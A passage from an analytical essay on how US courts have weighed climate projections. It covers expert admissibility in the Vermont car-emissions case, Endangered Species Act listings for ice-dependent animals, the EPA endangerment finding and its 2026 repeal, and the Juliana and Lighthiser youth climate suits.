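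On general acceptance, Sessions pointed out that Christy agreed that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, and that the climate can respond disproportionately to forcing. The judge also cited a peer-reviewed article by the glaciologist Richard Alley and colleagues, who wrote that science could not rule out ice sheets adding metres to the sea, and that the world could cross the threshold for this well before 2100. These claims are much weaker than Hansen's, because being unable to rule out a disaster does not mean agreeing that it is virtually certain, and the sea could take centuries to rise after the world crosses the threshold. The scientific community accepted Hansen's premises and took the danger seriously, but the opinion does not show that scientists generally accepted his forecast.

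The carmakers also called Hansen's opinions "pure speculation". The Supreme Court had held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. That rule threatened Hansen's testimony because he had no model of a collapsing ice sheet and relied on his own reading of the past. Sessions found that trained experts commonly extrapolate in this way and that Hansen had cited enough evidence to do so. But an expert's eminence does not guarantee this result, and in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) the judge excluded one of AI researcher Stuart Russell's opinions.

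The main objections to Rock's testimony were that he had not built the climate models and lacked the expertise to evaluate them, that the models ignored New England's coast and mountains, and that his evidence on skiing came from New Hampshire. Sessions answered that experts may rely on other experts, that the federal government had chosen these models for its national assessment, and that Vermont and New Hampshire are small neighbours with similar climates. He also said that a later study, which used nine models and better downscaling, had "validated" the results by finding nearly the same warming. But that study showed only that the models agreed with one another, which would not reveal an error they shared.

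### Why testimony beyond the IPCC's range got in

The carmakers repeatedly compared Hansen's figures with those of the IPCC, which had just projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Sessions called the comparison misleading. The IPCC's range included the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers, and ice sheets flowing at the rates seen between 1993 and 2003, but it left out the possible disintegration of the ice sheets, which accounted for most of the rise Hansen predicted. The range was therefore not evidence for or against his forecast of disintegration.

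Later IPCC reports match neither side's figures for sea level rise. The current likely range under very high emissions is entirely above the range the carmakers relied on, but its top is only about a sixth of the rise in Hansen's essay.

The legal standard also helped Hansen. Vermont had to show that his opinions were reliable, not that they were correct, and Rule 702 allows experts with competing methods to testify in the same trial. Under *Daubert*, the usual way to challenge "shaky but admissible evidence" is through cross-examination and contrary evidence. Sessions added that a liberal approach to admitting evidence made particular sense without a jury, since a judge is less likely to give an expert too much weight.

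Sessions treated several gaps in the expert testimony as questions of weight rather than admissibility, including the few years of data from one satellite and Rock's use of frost dates from a single city. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 discourages this, so a judge today might examine some of those gaps more closely. The amended rule would probably not have kept Hansen's testimony out, because the satellite was only one of his sources, but Vermont would have had to defend more carefully his inference from ancient sea levels to sea level rise this century.

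That step also does poorly under the approach Engel and Overpeck recommend to judges, which is to look to the scientific consensus, judge a model by how well its past results held up, and insist on an expert trained in climate science. Hansen easily met the last condition, but he had gone beyond the consensus on the collapse of the ice sheets and had no model of it with a record to examine.

### What the projections counted for

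Vermont won, but the climate projections had little to do with it. Both sides had agreed to assume that the EPA would grant California its waiver. Sessions held that the limits would then count as federal standards, so there was no conflict between state and federal law. In case that was wrong, he also considered whether the limits obstructed federal fuel economy policy. The carmakers had to prove that they did, largely by showing that the industry could not meet them, and he "remain[ed] unconvinced". Duleep's estimates were directly relevant to that question, unlike Hansen's.

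The court admitted the climate evidence as background. The carmakers had argued that the limits were useless, and Christy estimated that applying them across the whole country would lower the global temperature by about a hundredth of a degree by 2100. Hansen did not dispute the figure and claimed only that the limits were consistent with the cuts the world needed to make, and that other places might follow. Sessions accepted this as a reason for a state to act, citing *Massachusetts v. EPA* on solving large problems a step at a time.

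Sessions wrote in his findings that scientists widely accept that human emissions are warming the planet and that the consequences are likely to be harmful. He reported the more dramatic projections as Hansen's testimony and did not find that the sea would rise by any particular amount. He relied on Rock's testimony for the effects that warming would have on Vermont, but gave no weight to the exact number of degrees.

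The judge admitted a forecast of metres of sea level rise, but nobody in the case had to prove it. A plaintiff who needed that forecast to win would have faced a much harder trial, and would have had to overcome the concession that no model could predict how much the sea would rise or when. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. The Climate Litigation Database's file on *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie* contains no decision by an appeal court, and its last document is a motion to dismiss from April 2010.

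### Forecasting harm and explaining past harm

Lawyers and scientists have since argued over whether climate models would pass the reliability test again. Hansen and Rock were forecasting, but much of the argument concerns the use of models in event attribution, in which scientists estimate how much human emissions changed the odds or severity of a particular event. A town that sues an oil company over a flood has to show why the flood happened, and may use event attribution to do so.

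Scientists estimate how much human emissions have raised the risk of an event by running climate models with and without those emissions. Suppose a flood of a certain height happens once in 100 years in the runs without emissions and once in 25 years in the runs with them. Emissions have made the flood four times as likely, so scientists attribute 75 percent of the present risk to emissions and call this share the fraction of attributable risk.

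Anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, and scientists have scored old temperature projections this way. They can't check the attribution of a single flood like that, because they can never observe the world without emissions. Attribution does avoid the large uncertainty about future emissions, since it depends only on past emissions, which scientists know roughly. Models that pass the reliability test for one use may therefore still fail it for the other.

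### The case against admitting the models

In *An Inconvenient Burden of Proof* (2011), Harlow and Spencer argue that a plaintiff seeking damages must show first that carbon dioxide has materially changed the climate, and then that the change caused the plaintiff's own losses. They conclude that such plaintiffs cannot meet the *Daubert* standard on causation despite the scientific consensus, but allow that cases seeking only a court order may fare better.

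Spencer and Harlow, a lawyer who represents utilities, are right that the second step is hard, and Hansen's testimony would have helped little with it. The first step is much easier than they suggest. Christy, who works at the same university as Spencer, had conceded most of it under oath four years earlier as an expert for the carmakers.

Morrison, Manson and Wickersham (2020), in *Climate Change Science and the Daubert Standard*, predicted that judges would probably exclude the experts in the suits that Rhode Island, New York City, Baltimore and others had brought against oil companies. Their strongest point is that these plaintiffs claim local losses, and projections are least certain at local scale. They also worry that juries may take precise-looking numbers at face value. This concern somewhat weakens *Green Mountain* as a precedent, since Sessions relied partly on the absence of a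 jury. Their argument is weaker when it extends to climate prediction in general, because global temperature projections have a good record. Morrison and Manson are retired California judges, and Wickersham is an environmental litigation partner at the law firm Alston & Bird.

Wickersham returned to the subject with Matusovsky, a colleague from the same firm, in *The Evidentiary Admissibility of Extreme Weather Event Attribution Opinions* (2025). The paper focuses on World Weather Attribution, an academic group that often publishes its findings within days or weeks of a disaster, and relies on the group's 2024 paper on its method. The group's scientists combine models and observations in a weighted average, chosen partly to reduce the risk of missing a real effect of climate change. They then draw on knowledge outside the calculation to write an "overarching message".

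Wickersham and Matusovsky call this subjective and biased. The last step does involve judgment, and a lawyer could fairly ask how the group got from the average to the message. The charge of bias is less convincing. Scientists usually try harder to avoid false alarms than missed effects, but a civil court has no reason to, so a method that puts more weight on avoiding missed effects may be closer to the civil standard of proof.

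Their best objection is to the way some researchers turn attribution into money. Suppose the flood in the earlier example did $100 million of damage. Multiplying by 75 percent attributes $75 million of that to emissions. But without emissions, a flood a few centimetres lower might still have happened that day and done $90 million of damage, in which case emissions added only $10 million. Multiplying works for events that either happen or don't, but floods and hurricanes vary in severity, so it can greatly overstate the damage due to emissions.

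### The case for admitting them

*Admitting Evidence of Climate Change Under Daubert* (Brose, 2023), a law student's note, argues that climate science probably fails *Daubert* if judges treat it as pure science, and that they should instead treat climate modellers as highly qualified technicians. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the reliability test to every kind of expert and let judges use only the factors that help them assess the expert in front of them. Brose argues that courts routinely admit forensic examiners on those terms and that climate modellers have a stronger claim to be admitted.

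Sessions had already done much the same in 2007, when he cited *Kumho Tire* and set aside factors that did not suit a forecast. The comparison with forensics supports treating experts consistently but does little to show that climate projections are reliable. Wickersham and Matusovsky draw the opposite lesson from the same history, in which courts admitted bite-mark and firearm comparisons for decades before investigators found that many of the methods had little scientific validation. A judge who knows this may prefer to be stricter with everyone. Brose also concedes more than he needed to, because scientists have tested global temperature projections against later observations. He calls his note "a plea to judges" and wants climate suits to succeed.

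Another proposal, from a 2019 paper in *Climatic Change* quoted by Wickersham and Matusovsky, would change the test itself. The paper describes testability as "an insurmountable hurdle" for estimates of attributable risk and concludes that the criteria are at fault. It would drop testability and error rate for this kind of evidence and ask directly how reliable the estimate is. Its researchers, some of them climate modellers, had German public research funding and declared no conflict of interest.

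The researchers are right that a demand nobody could meet doesn't help a judge decide which estimates are better. But a judge would still need some way to measure reliability, and they acknowledge that courts would depend on scientists to supply one. Trial judges can already do some of this under *Kumho Tire*. Removing the two factors altogether would also deprive judges of a useful question when it can be answered, as it could for Duleep's cars.

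Hackney, in *Flipping Daubert*, points out that plaintiffs can use the same rule against a defendant's experts, for instance by asking whether a weather forecaster is qualified to speak about climate. Christy might have faced such a challenge in Vermont. He did not claim to be an expert in building the climate models he criticized, and he had used their combined results in his own report.

Judges have had few chances to settle the argument. Wickersham and Matusovsky wrote in 2025 that most climate cases had ended on procedural grounds, leaving little analysis of whether attribution evidence would survive a challenge. Even a trial may not produce a ruling on whether the evidence is admissible. Brose reports that when young people in Montana took their state to trial in 2023, the state filed no motion to exclude the climate models.

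## Polar bears, seals and the greenhouse gas endangerment finding: projections adopted by an agency

In Vermont, the state's climate experts had to withstand a challenge before a trial judge. When a federal agency adopts a climate projection, by contrast, its staff have weighed the studies, invited public comment and published their reasons before the case reaches court. The judges normally hear no witnesses and review only the written record, so an agency can win with a forecast the judges would not have chosen themselves.

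*Baltimore Gas*, the 1983 nuclear waste case, shows what an agency has to do to earn this deference. The Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's optimistic assumption that buried waste would never leak, but not only because the science was hard. The Commission had also admitted the uncertainty and used the assumption only in a general table of environmental effects, where other figures erred on the pessimistic side.

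### How far ahead is "foreseeable"?

Under the Endangered Species Act, a species is "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future". Congress did not say how many years that covers. Officials must decide from the best scientific data available, so they can't put off a decision until better data arrives. For animals that live on sea ice, how far ahead officials look can determine whether the species counts as threatened, because the ice is likely to keep shrinking throughout the century.

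Polar bears hunt seals from the ice. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the bear as threatened in 2008, when 20,000 to 25,000 remained, and set the foreseeable future at 45 years. That is about three generations of bears, and about as far ahead as scientists can project before the choice of emissions scenario makes much difference. Government scientists projected that about two thirds of the world's polar bears could be gone by the middle of the century.

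Alaska, hunting groups and industry groups sued, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld the listing. The challengers had attacked the population models, one of which relied on the judgment of a single polar bear expert. The Service had acknowledged that weakness and used the models only to confirm the general direction of the trend, and the court accepted this use. The challengers also argued that "likely" had to have the IPCC's meaning, a probability of about two in three or more, but the court found that the Service had used the word in its ordinary sense. The court said several of the other objections were just "competing views about policy and science". Environmental groups had argued in the trial court that the bear was already endangered, but they lost because that court also deferred to the Service.

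The National Marine Fisheries Service looked almost twice as far ahead for the bearded seal, which gives birth and nurses its pups on ice over shallow water, where the adults feed on the sea floor. Although the population of the Bering and Chukchi seas numbered about 155,000, the agency listed it as threatened in 2012 because it projected that the loss of ice would endanger the seals by 2095. A federal judge in Alaska threw out the listing as too speculative, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored it in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016).

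The oil industry argued that projections beyond 2050 are volatile, which is true, since emissions scenarios diverge after mid-century. The court accepted the projections because the agency had disclosed this problem and had a reasonable method for handling it. The ice kept shrinking in every scenario, though at different rates. The court added that the agency did not have to calculate how many seals would die, and that the Act does not require research that is "ironclad and absolute".

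The court's reasoning is more persuasive about the ice than about the seals. Modellers can check ice projections against satellite records, but nobody had observed a population of bearded seals living without ice, so the agency inferred the effect from how the seals breed and feed. That inference was enough for a listing, but someone suing for damages would have had to prove the effect.

The agency lost the Pacific walrus case. Female walruses rest on ice between dives, and when the ice retreats they crowd onto beaches, where stampedes can crush the calves. In 2011 the Fish and Wildlife Service looked ahead to 2100 and concluded that the walrus deserved protection, but put off the listing because other species had priority. In 2017 it shortened the horizon to 2060, called predictions beyond that speculative, and decided that the walrus did not need to be listed. The Ninth Circuit rejected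 that decision in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Haaland* (2021) because the Service had contradicted its earlier findings in a short document without properly explaining why. The court did not hold that the 2060 horizon itself was wrong.

| Animal | Agency decision | Years ahead | Appeal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Listed, 2008 | 45 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Bearded seal | Listed, 2012 | 83 | Upheld, 2016 |
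| Pacific walrus | Refused, 2017 | 43 (89 in the 2011 finding) | Rejected, 2021 |

The Fish and Wildlife Service won in court when it looked 45 years ahead for the polar bear and lost when it looked 43 years ahead for the walrus, so the length of the horizon cannot explain the results. The seal agency had also changed its practice, but it gave reasons for the change. In 2008 it had looked only as far as 2050 for another ice seal.

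### The finding of 2009

After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA had to make the judgment it had avoided, and in December 2009 it found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. It relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the federal government's climate research programme rather than carrying out its own climate research.

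Industry groups and several states, including Texas, challenged this endangerment finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). They argued that the EPA had delegated its judgment to the IPCC. The D.C. Circuit answered that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" every time it faced a scientific question. The challengers also pointed out that the IPCC had misstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but the court found that the EPA had not relied on that number.

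The challengers also objected that the EPA had never said how much warming, or what probability of harm, counts as dangerous. The court held that it did not need to. It followed *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 decision about lead in petrol, which treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so that an agency may act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm". The footnote in *Massachusetts* about drastic injuries seemed to offer plaintiffs a similar argument, but *Clapper* later made it hard to use. An agency has a firmer basis than a plaintiff for acting on a small chance of disaster, because Congress has told it to take precautions.

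The Supreme Court later reviewed some of the permit rules that followed from the finding but declined to review the finding itself. The EPA went on to rely on the finding for other sources of emissions. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* lists later rules on methane from oil and gas sites and a separate finding on aircraft.

### The science returns, then drops out

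In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers it had chosen. They included John Christy, who had testified for the carmakers in Vermont, and Roy Spencer, who had argued alongside Harlow that climate damages suits could not pass *Daubert*. The group argued that many models exaggerate warming and that researchers rely too heavily on the highest emissions scenarios. It also expected American policy to have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. The EPA cited the report in August 2025 when it proposed to rescind the finding.

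The National Academies' own review, published in September, concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that later evidence had strengthened it, and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The Energy Department's researchers had a reasonable point about the highest emissions path, but much of the harm the EPA had to consider has already begun and does not depend on that path. State Attorneys General's *State and Local Government Climate Change Impacts* (2025) gave the agency local evidence of this, including that Phoenix reached at least 110 degrees Fahrenheit on 70 days in 2024.

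Two environmental groups sued over how the Energy Department set up its panel. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views. The EPA dropped the panel's report before issuing its final rule in February. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind* quotes a footnote in which the agency wrote that it "is not relying" on the report for any part of the decision.

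The EPA now argued that it had no power to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate, so it did not have to resolve the scientific dispute. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) describes three justifications. The first is that the Clean Air Act, as the EPA reads it, covers only pollution with local or regional effects. The second is that Congress had not spoken clearly enough to give the agency such broad power. The third is that even if the agency had the power, the "futility" of the standards would support repealing them. Only the futility argument depends on a climate projection.

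### The futility calculation

In its futility analysis, the EPA made the same kind of argument that Christy made in Vermont about the state's car limits, but with newer models. The agency ran an intermediate scenario for global emissions through FaIR, a simplified climate model that calculates temperatures from emissions, and then ran it again without the emissions of American road vehicles. The difference between the two runs was the vehicles' contribution to warming, and the agency used a second model, BRICK, to estimate the effect on sea level. The EPA concluded that the vehicles would add 0.037 degrees Celsius by 2100, which it considered too little to matter.

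The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups suing over the repeal, tried to reproduce this. Robo, Rychowski and colleagues, in *Technical Memorandum on Modeling*, found that the EPA had published emissions for only three of the 74 years it modelled and released none of its files for the two climate models. The file for heavy trucks was blank. They filled the gaps with estimates and got 0.045 degrees. They then tried assuming that cars and trucks stay as clean as they are today, and separately that they go back to how they were around 2009, before the EPA regulated them.

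| Vehicles assumed | Warming they add by 2100 | By 2200 | Sea level rise they add by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's projection, as reconstructed | 0.045°C | 0.115°C | 1.45 cm |
| Today's vehicles | 0.053°C | 0.170°C | 1.61 cm |
| Vehicles of about 2009 | 0.094°C | 0.269°C | 3.57 cm |

The last row counts emissions from 2009 and the others from 2027, which accounts for some of the gap.

The physics is largely undisputed. The IPCC's best estimate is that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees. The reconstructed vehicle emissions total roughly 105 billion tonnes between 2027 and 2100, which gives 0.047 degrees of warming, close to the model's result.

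Some of the corrections would help the EPA. Its published emissions for heavy trucks are higher than the figures Robo and colleagues got from the agency's own emissions model, so using the lower figures would shrink the vehicles' contribution. The EPA also counted every vehicle on the road, although it can set standards only for new ones. Vehicles from 2027 onwards account for about 87 percent of the emissions up to 2100. The EPA presented another version with the contribution cut in half. This is a fair approximation of standards that eliminate half the emissions, since warming rises almost in proportion to emissions, although Robo and colleagues call it arbitrary.

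The result depends on how far ahead the analysis extends, as it did for the walrus. In the reconstruction, the vehicles' share of the warming after 2027 is 3 percent in 2100 and almost 6 percent in 2200. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so an analysis that ends in 2100 leaves out a large part of the warming that today's cars will cause. But nobody knows what people will drive in 2150, and the reconstruction assumes that the vehicles' emissions stay constant after 2055. The EPA's choice to stop at 2100 is easier to defend than the Service's was for the walrus, though the agency would still have to explain why later harm does not count.

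### Whether a small number means a futile rule

Robo and colleagues' most important objection is that a fraction of a degree does not measure harm. They multiplied the emissions by the EPA's own 2023 estimates of the damage done by each tonne and got $17.6 trillion of damage worldwide by 2100. That figure discounts future losses at 2 percent a year. It falls to $10.1 trillion at 2.5 percent and rises to $32 trillion at 1.5 percent, so it depends heavily on how much weight people give to the future.

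They also quote an analysis by the legal scholar Jessica Wentz, who calculated that 0.037 degrees of warming, the EPA's own figure, would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented heat.

These numbers need as much scrutiny as the EPA's. Most of the $17.6 trillion would fall outside the United States, and it is the cost of all the vehicles' emissions, only some of which the standards would prevent. The table for 2009-style vehicles contains an apparent mistake. Damage up to 2050 falls from $6.5 trillion to $5 trillion when the discount rate drops from 2.5 to 2 percent, though a lower rate should make it rise. Robo and colleagues' warning that the sea along the Gulf Coast could rise an extra 55.5 centimetres by 2200 uses the higher of two model runs, and the other gives 12.1 centimetres.

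Still, the right test is to compare a rule's benefits with its cost. Almost any single source of emissions looks negligible beside the world total. If a 3 percent share of future warming were too small to regulate, a government could split the whole problem into about 33 such shares and regulate none of them. A rule with a tiny effect on temperature is worth having if it costs less than the damage it prevents, which nobody can tell from the temperature effect alone.

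In 2010 the EPA estimated that its first greenhouse gas standards for cars would lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.006 to 0.015 degrees, and it adopted them anyway. Industry groups told the D.C. Circuit in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* that the standards would not meaningfully reduce the danger. The court rejected the argument and noted the EPA's estimate that the standards would prevent about 960 million tonnes of emissions. That decision still binds the court's three-judge panels, which is a serious obstacle to arguing there that such standards are futile.

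The procedural objection may be easier still for a judge to accept, because it doesn't require deciding whose model is better. The agency did this modelling after the public comment period had closed, so nobody could question it before the rule became final. In April 2026 the environmental groups and 24 state attorneys general petitioned the EPA to reopen the matter, arguing that the public could not have expected the new analysis from the proposal. But if the EPA loses on this point alone, it can publish its files, take comments and reach the same conclusion again.

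### What the end of *Chevron* changes

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges in the wildlife cases now decide for themselves what "foreseeable future" means. An oil company could argue that the phrase can never reach as far as 2095, and the agency's contrary view would not bind the court. The agency still decides whether a particular ice projection is reliable. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway for Utah's oil, the Court repeated the *Baltimore Gas* line that judges should be "most deferential" to such predictions.

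The end of *Chevron* deference could help or hurt the endangerment finding. The EPA gets no deference for its new reading of the Clean Air Act, and the Court held in 2007 that the Act plainly covers greenhouse gases. But if the justices now accept the new reading, it will bind later administrations, whereas under *Chevron* a future EPA could sometimes have returned to the old one. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that such a ruling would prevent any later government from regulating greenhouse gases under the Act. A ruling that upheld only the futility analysis would constrain later administrations much less, since they could run the models again and explain why they had reached a different view.

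### Back in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published the repeal, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Eighteen young people sued the same day, and an electric vehicle trade association sued two days later. In March, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties filed a new case called *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

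The Climate Litigation Database records that the challengers asked the court that month to delay the main written arguments until the EPA had answered the petitions about its modelling. In May the young people asked the judges to block the repeal while the case continues. *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding* (Guillén, 2026) reports their estimate that cars sold in the meantime would emit an extra 942 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. By the IPCC's rule of thumb, that is about 0.0004 degrees of warming. The challengers use tonnes, which make the effect look large, and the EPA uses degrees, which make it look small.

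The case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). Analysts told Bloomberg Government that it was almost guaranteed to reach the Supreme Court (*EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead*, 2026). Three of the four justices who dissented in 2007 are still on the Court (*From Massachusetts to Major Questions*). They and the three justices President Trump appointed held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that the agency needed clear permission from Congress to reshape the power industry.

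## Juliana v. United States and Lighthiser v. Trump: projections believed, cases dismissed

In the wildlife and car cases, judges reviewed decisions that Congress had told an agency to make. The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* relied on the Constitution alone. In August 2015, 21 children and young adults sued the federal government in Oregon, joined by an environmental group and by James Hansen, the climate scientist who had testified in Vermont, as guardian for "future generations". They argued that the Fifth Amendment's protection of life, liberty and property includes a right to a climate that can sustain human life, and that the government had violated that right through fifty years of leases, permits and subsidies for fossil fuels. They asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw carbon dioxide out of the air.

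Judge Ann Aiken refused to dismiss Juliana. In 2018 it reached summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

### The evidence in 2018

The plaintiffs had many expert witnesses. In a declaration filed at the start of the case, Hansen (2015) relied on a study he had written with 17 colleagues. They concluded that even two degrees Celsius of warming since pre-industrial times would probably have disastrous and irreversible consequences, and that atmospheric carbon dioxide had to fall to 350 parts per million; by 2020 it was above 410.

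Some of the projections concerned a single house. Levi (2019), a plaintiff from Satellite Beach, Florida, described maps on which Hansen had marked the rising sea. They showed the ocean reaching the family's doorstep within a few decades and water filling the house by 2100 unless emissions fell substantially. Harold Wanless, another expert, expected flooding to drive the family out long before 2100. The glaciologist Rignot (2019), who has studied how the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will respond to warming, also contributed a report.

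The government disputed little of this. It argued that the plaintiffs should have challenged individual agency decisions, that climate change harms everyone and so gives nobody in particular a right to sue, and that any flood depended on too many other people's choices to be traced to its policies. It also argued that no court could provide the remedy. Aiken rejected most of these arguments and would have held a trial, but she reluctantly let the government appeal first.

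### Fifteen to thirty feet

On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one against the plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). Judge Andrew Hurwitz, writing for himself and Judge Mary Murguia, began by summarizing the plaintiffs' evidence. He wrote, without citing a document for either figure, that the planet may warm by more than 6 degrees by the end of the century and that the sea may rise "15 to 30 feet by 2100".

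The IPCC's figures were far lower. In 2013 its likely range for sea level rise on the highest emissions path was 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. In September 2019, four months before the ruling, it raised the range to 0.61 to 1.10 metres. The U.S. Global Change Research Program (2017), which assesses climate science for the federal government, gave a very likely range of 1 to 4 feet, with low confidence in the upper end. Judge Josephine Staton, who dissented, took her figure from a 2017 report by the government's ocean agency, NOAA. It matches the most extreme of the report's six scenarios, though she presented it as what government scientists project on current trends.

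| Source | Sea level rise by 2100 |
|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013, highest emissions path | 1.7 to 3.2 ft |
| IPCC, 2019, highest emissions path | 2.0 to 3.6 ft |
| U.S. Global Change Research Program, 2017 | 1 to 4 ft |
| NOAA's extreme scenario, quoted by the dissent | over 8 ft |
| *Juliana* majority | 15 to 30 ft |

The ranges start from slightly different years, which makes little difference here. The lowest rise the majority mentioned, 15 feet, is about four times the top of the IPCC's 2019 range. It is close to Hansen's projection of at least six metres (20 feet) within a century, made in the essay the carmakers attacked in Vermont. A 15-foot rise is not impossible, because the IPCC's likely ranges do not rule out worse outcomes and the ice sheets are the least certain part of the forecast. But Hurwitz did not tell readers that the figure was far outside mainstream estimates. It is also nearly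 twice the dissent's figure, and neither judge mentioned the difference.

Neither the judges nor the government had a reason to correct the sea-level figure. At summary judgment, judges must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting the motion. The government wanted to win on the law, and a dispute about ice sheets would have suggested that the case needed a trial. The figure also didn't affect the result, since the plaintiffs would have lost whether it was 3 feet or 30. The majority's summary is therefore good evidence of what the plaintiffs' experts were prepared to say, but not of how far the sea will rise. A lawyer who quotes it as an appeal court's finding is misusing it.

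### An order too small or too large

The majority agreed that the plaintiffs had a real injury. Levi's family had evacuated their home several times because of floods, and another plaintiff said water scarcity had forced her to move away from relatives on the Navajo Reservation. These harms had already happened, so the judges did not need a projection to find an injury.

The majority also found enough evidence of causation for a trial. The United States produced about 15 percent of the world's emissions, and about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted in the country came from federal land and waters. Multiplying the two suggests that federal leasing accounts for a little under 4 percent of world emissions, though this is a rough figure because the country exports some of the fuel and other producers would replace part of it if leasing stopped.

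The plaintiffs lost on redressability, which required that an order be substantially likely to relieve their injuries and that a court have the power to make it. The judges thought a declaration that the government was violating the Constitution would comfort the plaintiffs but not protect their homes. An order to stop the leases and subsidies would do more, but the plaintiffs' experts had not claimed that it would stop carbon dioxide from rising. One had written that cutting emissions by one or two percent a year "will not suffice". Another called for "nearly complete decarbonization", and a third listed measures from efficient lighting to hydrogen-powered aircraft.

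The majority was therefore sceptical that an order would help. But it dismissed the case mainly because, even if the experts' target of 350 parts per million was right, only a comprehensive plan could meet it, and a judge could not supervise one. Someone would have to decide how much to spend on public transport and how fast to build wind farms, and a court would then have to check the results for decades.

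The more severe the danger the plaintiffs' experts described, the larger the remedy it required, until no judge would order one large enough. A more modest forecast would have made a modest order look useful, but it would also have weakened the claim that the government was making the climate unliveable.

Staton had described the right at stake as one against the destruction of the country. Hurwitz replied that all citizens would feel "the dissolution of the Republic" equally, so none of them would have the individual injury that standing requires. A plaintiff could still sue over her own flooded house, but the larger the disaster she describes, the less particular the injury is to her.

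### Staton's reply

Staton agreed that no lawsuit could stop climate change, but she argued that the majority had misdescribed the injury. The plaintiffs claimed a right not to be pushed past a point of no return, rather than a right to be free of all climate change. She reasoned that each cut in emissions matters more as the world approaches that point, so an order that only delayed reaching it would still be worthwhile. She cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which a small reduction had been enough for standing. The majority answered that Massachusetts had sued as a state with a procedural right, and that Staton offered no way to measure how much climate change the Constitution allows.

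Staton's argument doesn't depend on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5 degrees of warming, and the world is heading for 3. A court order that reduced final warming by 0.01 degrees would then cut the chance of crossing the threshold by half a percentage point, which is a large benefit if crossing it would mean losing every coastal city.

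Avoiding 0.01 degrees of warming would also take a very large order. By the IPCC's best estimate, it means avoiding about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly four years of American fossil fuel emissions, and the plaintiff would still face almost the same risk after the order. An agency may act on that sort of reasoning, but a plaintiff has to show that relief is likely. Reducing the risk by half a percentage point falls well short of that unless a court counts the reduction itself as relief, which Judge Staton, in dissent, was willing to do and the majority was not.

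Her argument about the courts' power was stronger. Federal judges have supervised school desegregation and whole prison systems for years, so difficulty alone can't be the reason to refuse to supervise a remedy. The majority's better argument was that a judge can tell whether a school is segregated, but has no comparable standard for deciding whether a national energy plan is good enough.

### The end of *Juliana*

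The *Amicus Curiae Brief of Youth Experts in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2020), filed on behalf of seventeen of the plaintiffs' experts, supported a request for a rehearing. The Ninth Circuit denied the request in 2021. The plaintiffs then dropped their demand for a plan and asked mainly for a declaration. Aiken accepted the new complaint in June 2023 and again refused to dismiss the case in a later order, *Juliana, et al v United States of America, et al*. She wrote that the parties "do not disagree" that the climate crisis threatens human survival.

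The government went back to the Ninth Circuit. On 1 May 2024 a new panel ordered Aiken to dismiss the case without allowing another amendment, because the 2020 ruling had already rejected a declaration as the sole remedy and left her no discretion to continue. She dismissed it that day. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal, a refusal that sets no precedent. The case had lasted almost ten years without any expert being cross-examined at trial.

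### *Lighthiser*: three executive orders and 205 million tonnes

Two months later, several of the same plaintiffs filed a narrower case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, challenging three executive orders that President Trump signed in early 2025. One directed agencies to remove obstacles to energy production, another declared a national energy emergency, and the third promoted coal. The 22 plaintiffs asked a judge to stop officials from carrying out the orders, rather than to require a plan.

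Judge Dana Christensen held a hearing in Missoula, Montana, on 16 and 17 September 2025. Five of the young plaintiffs testified, the first young climate plaintiffs to do so in a federal court, according to a press release quoted in the ABA Journal's *Federal judge’s decision tossing youths' climate lawsuit had 'silver lining'*. Five experts also appeared, including the climate scientist Steven Running, the economist Geoffrey Heal and the energy engineer Mark Jacobson. The government called no witnesses.

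The central projection came from Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller, who estimated in writing that the orders would add 205 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2027 and 510 million a year by 2035. Because he forecast emissions rather than climate, Running linked the increase to the plaintiffs by testifying that every extra tonne worsens heat, smoke and floods, and that an increase of this size was scientifically significant.

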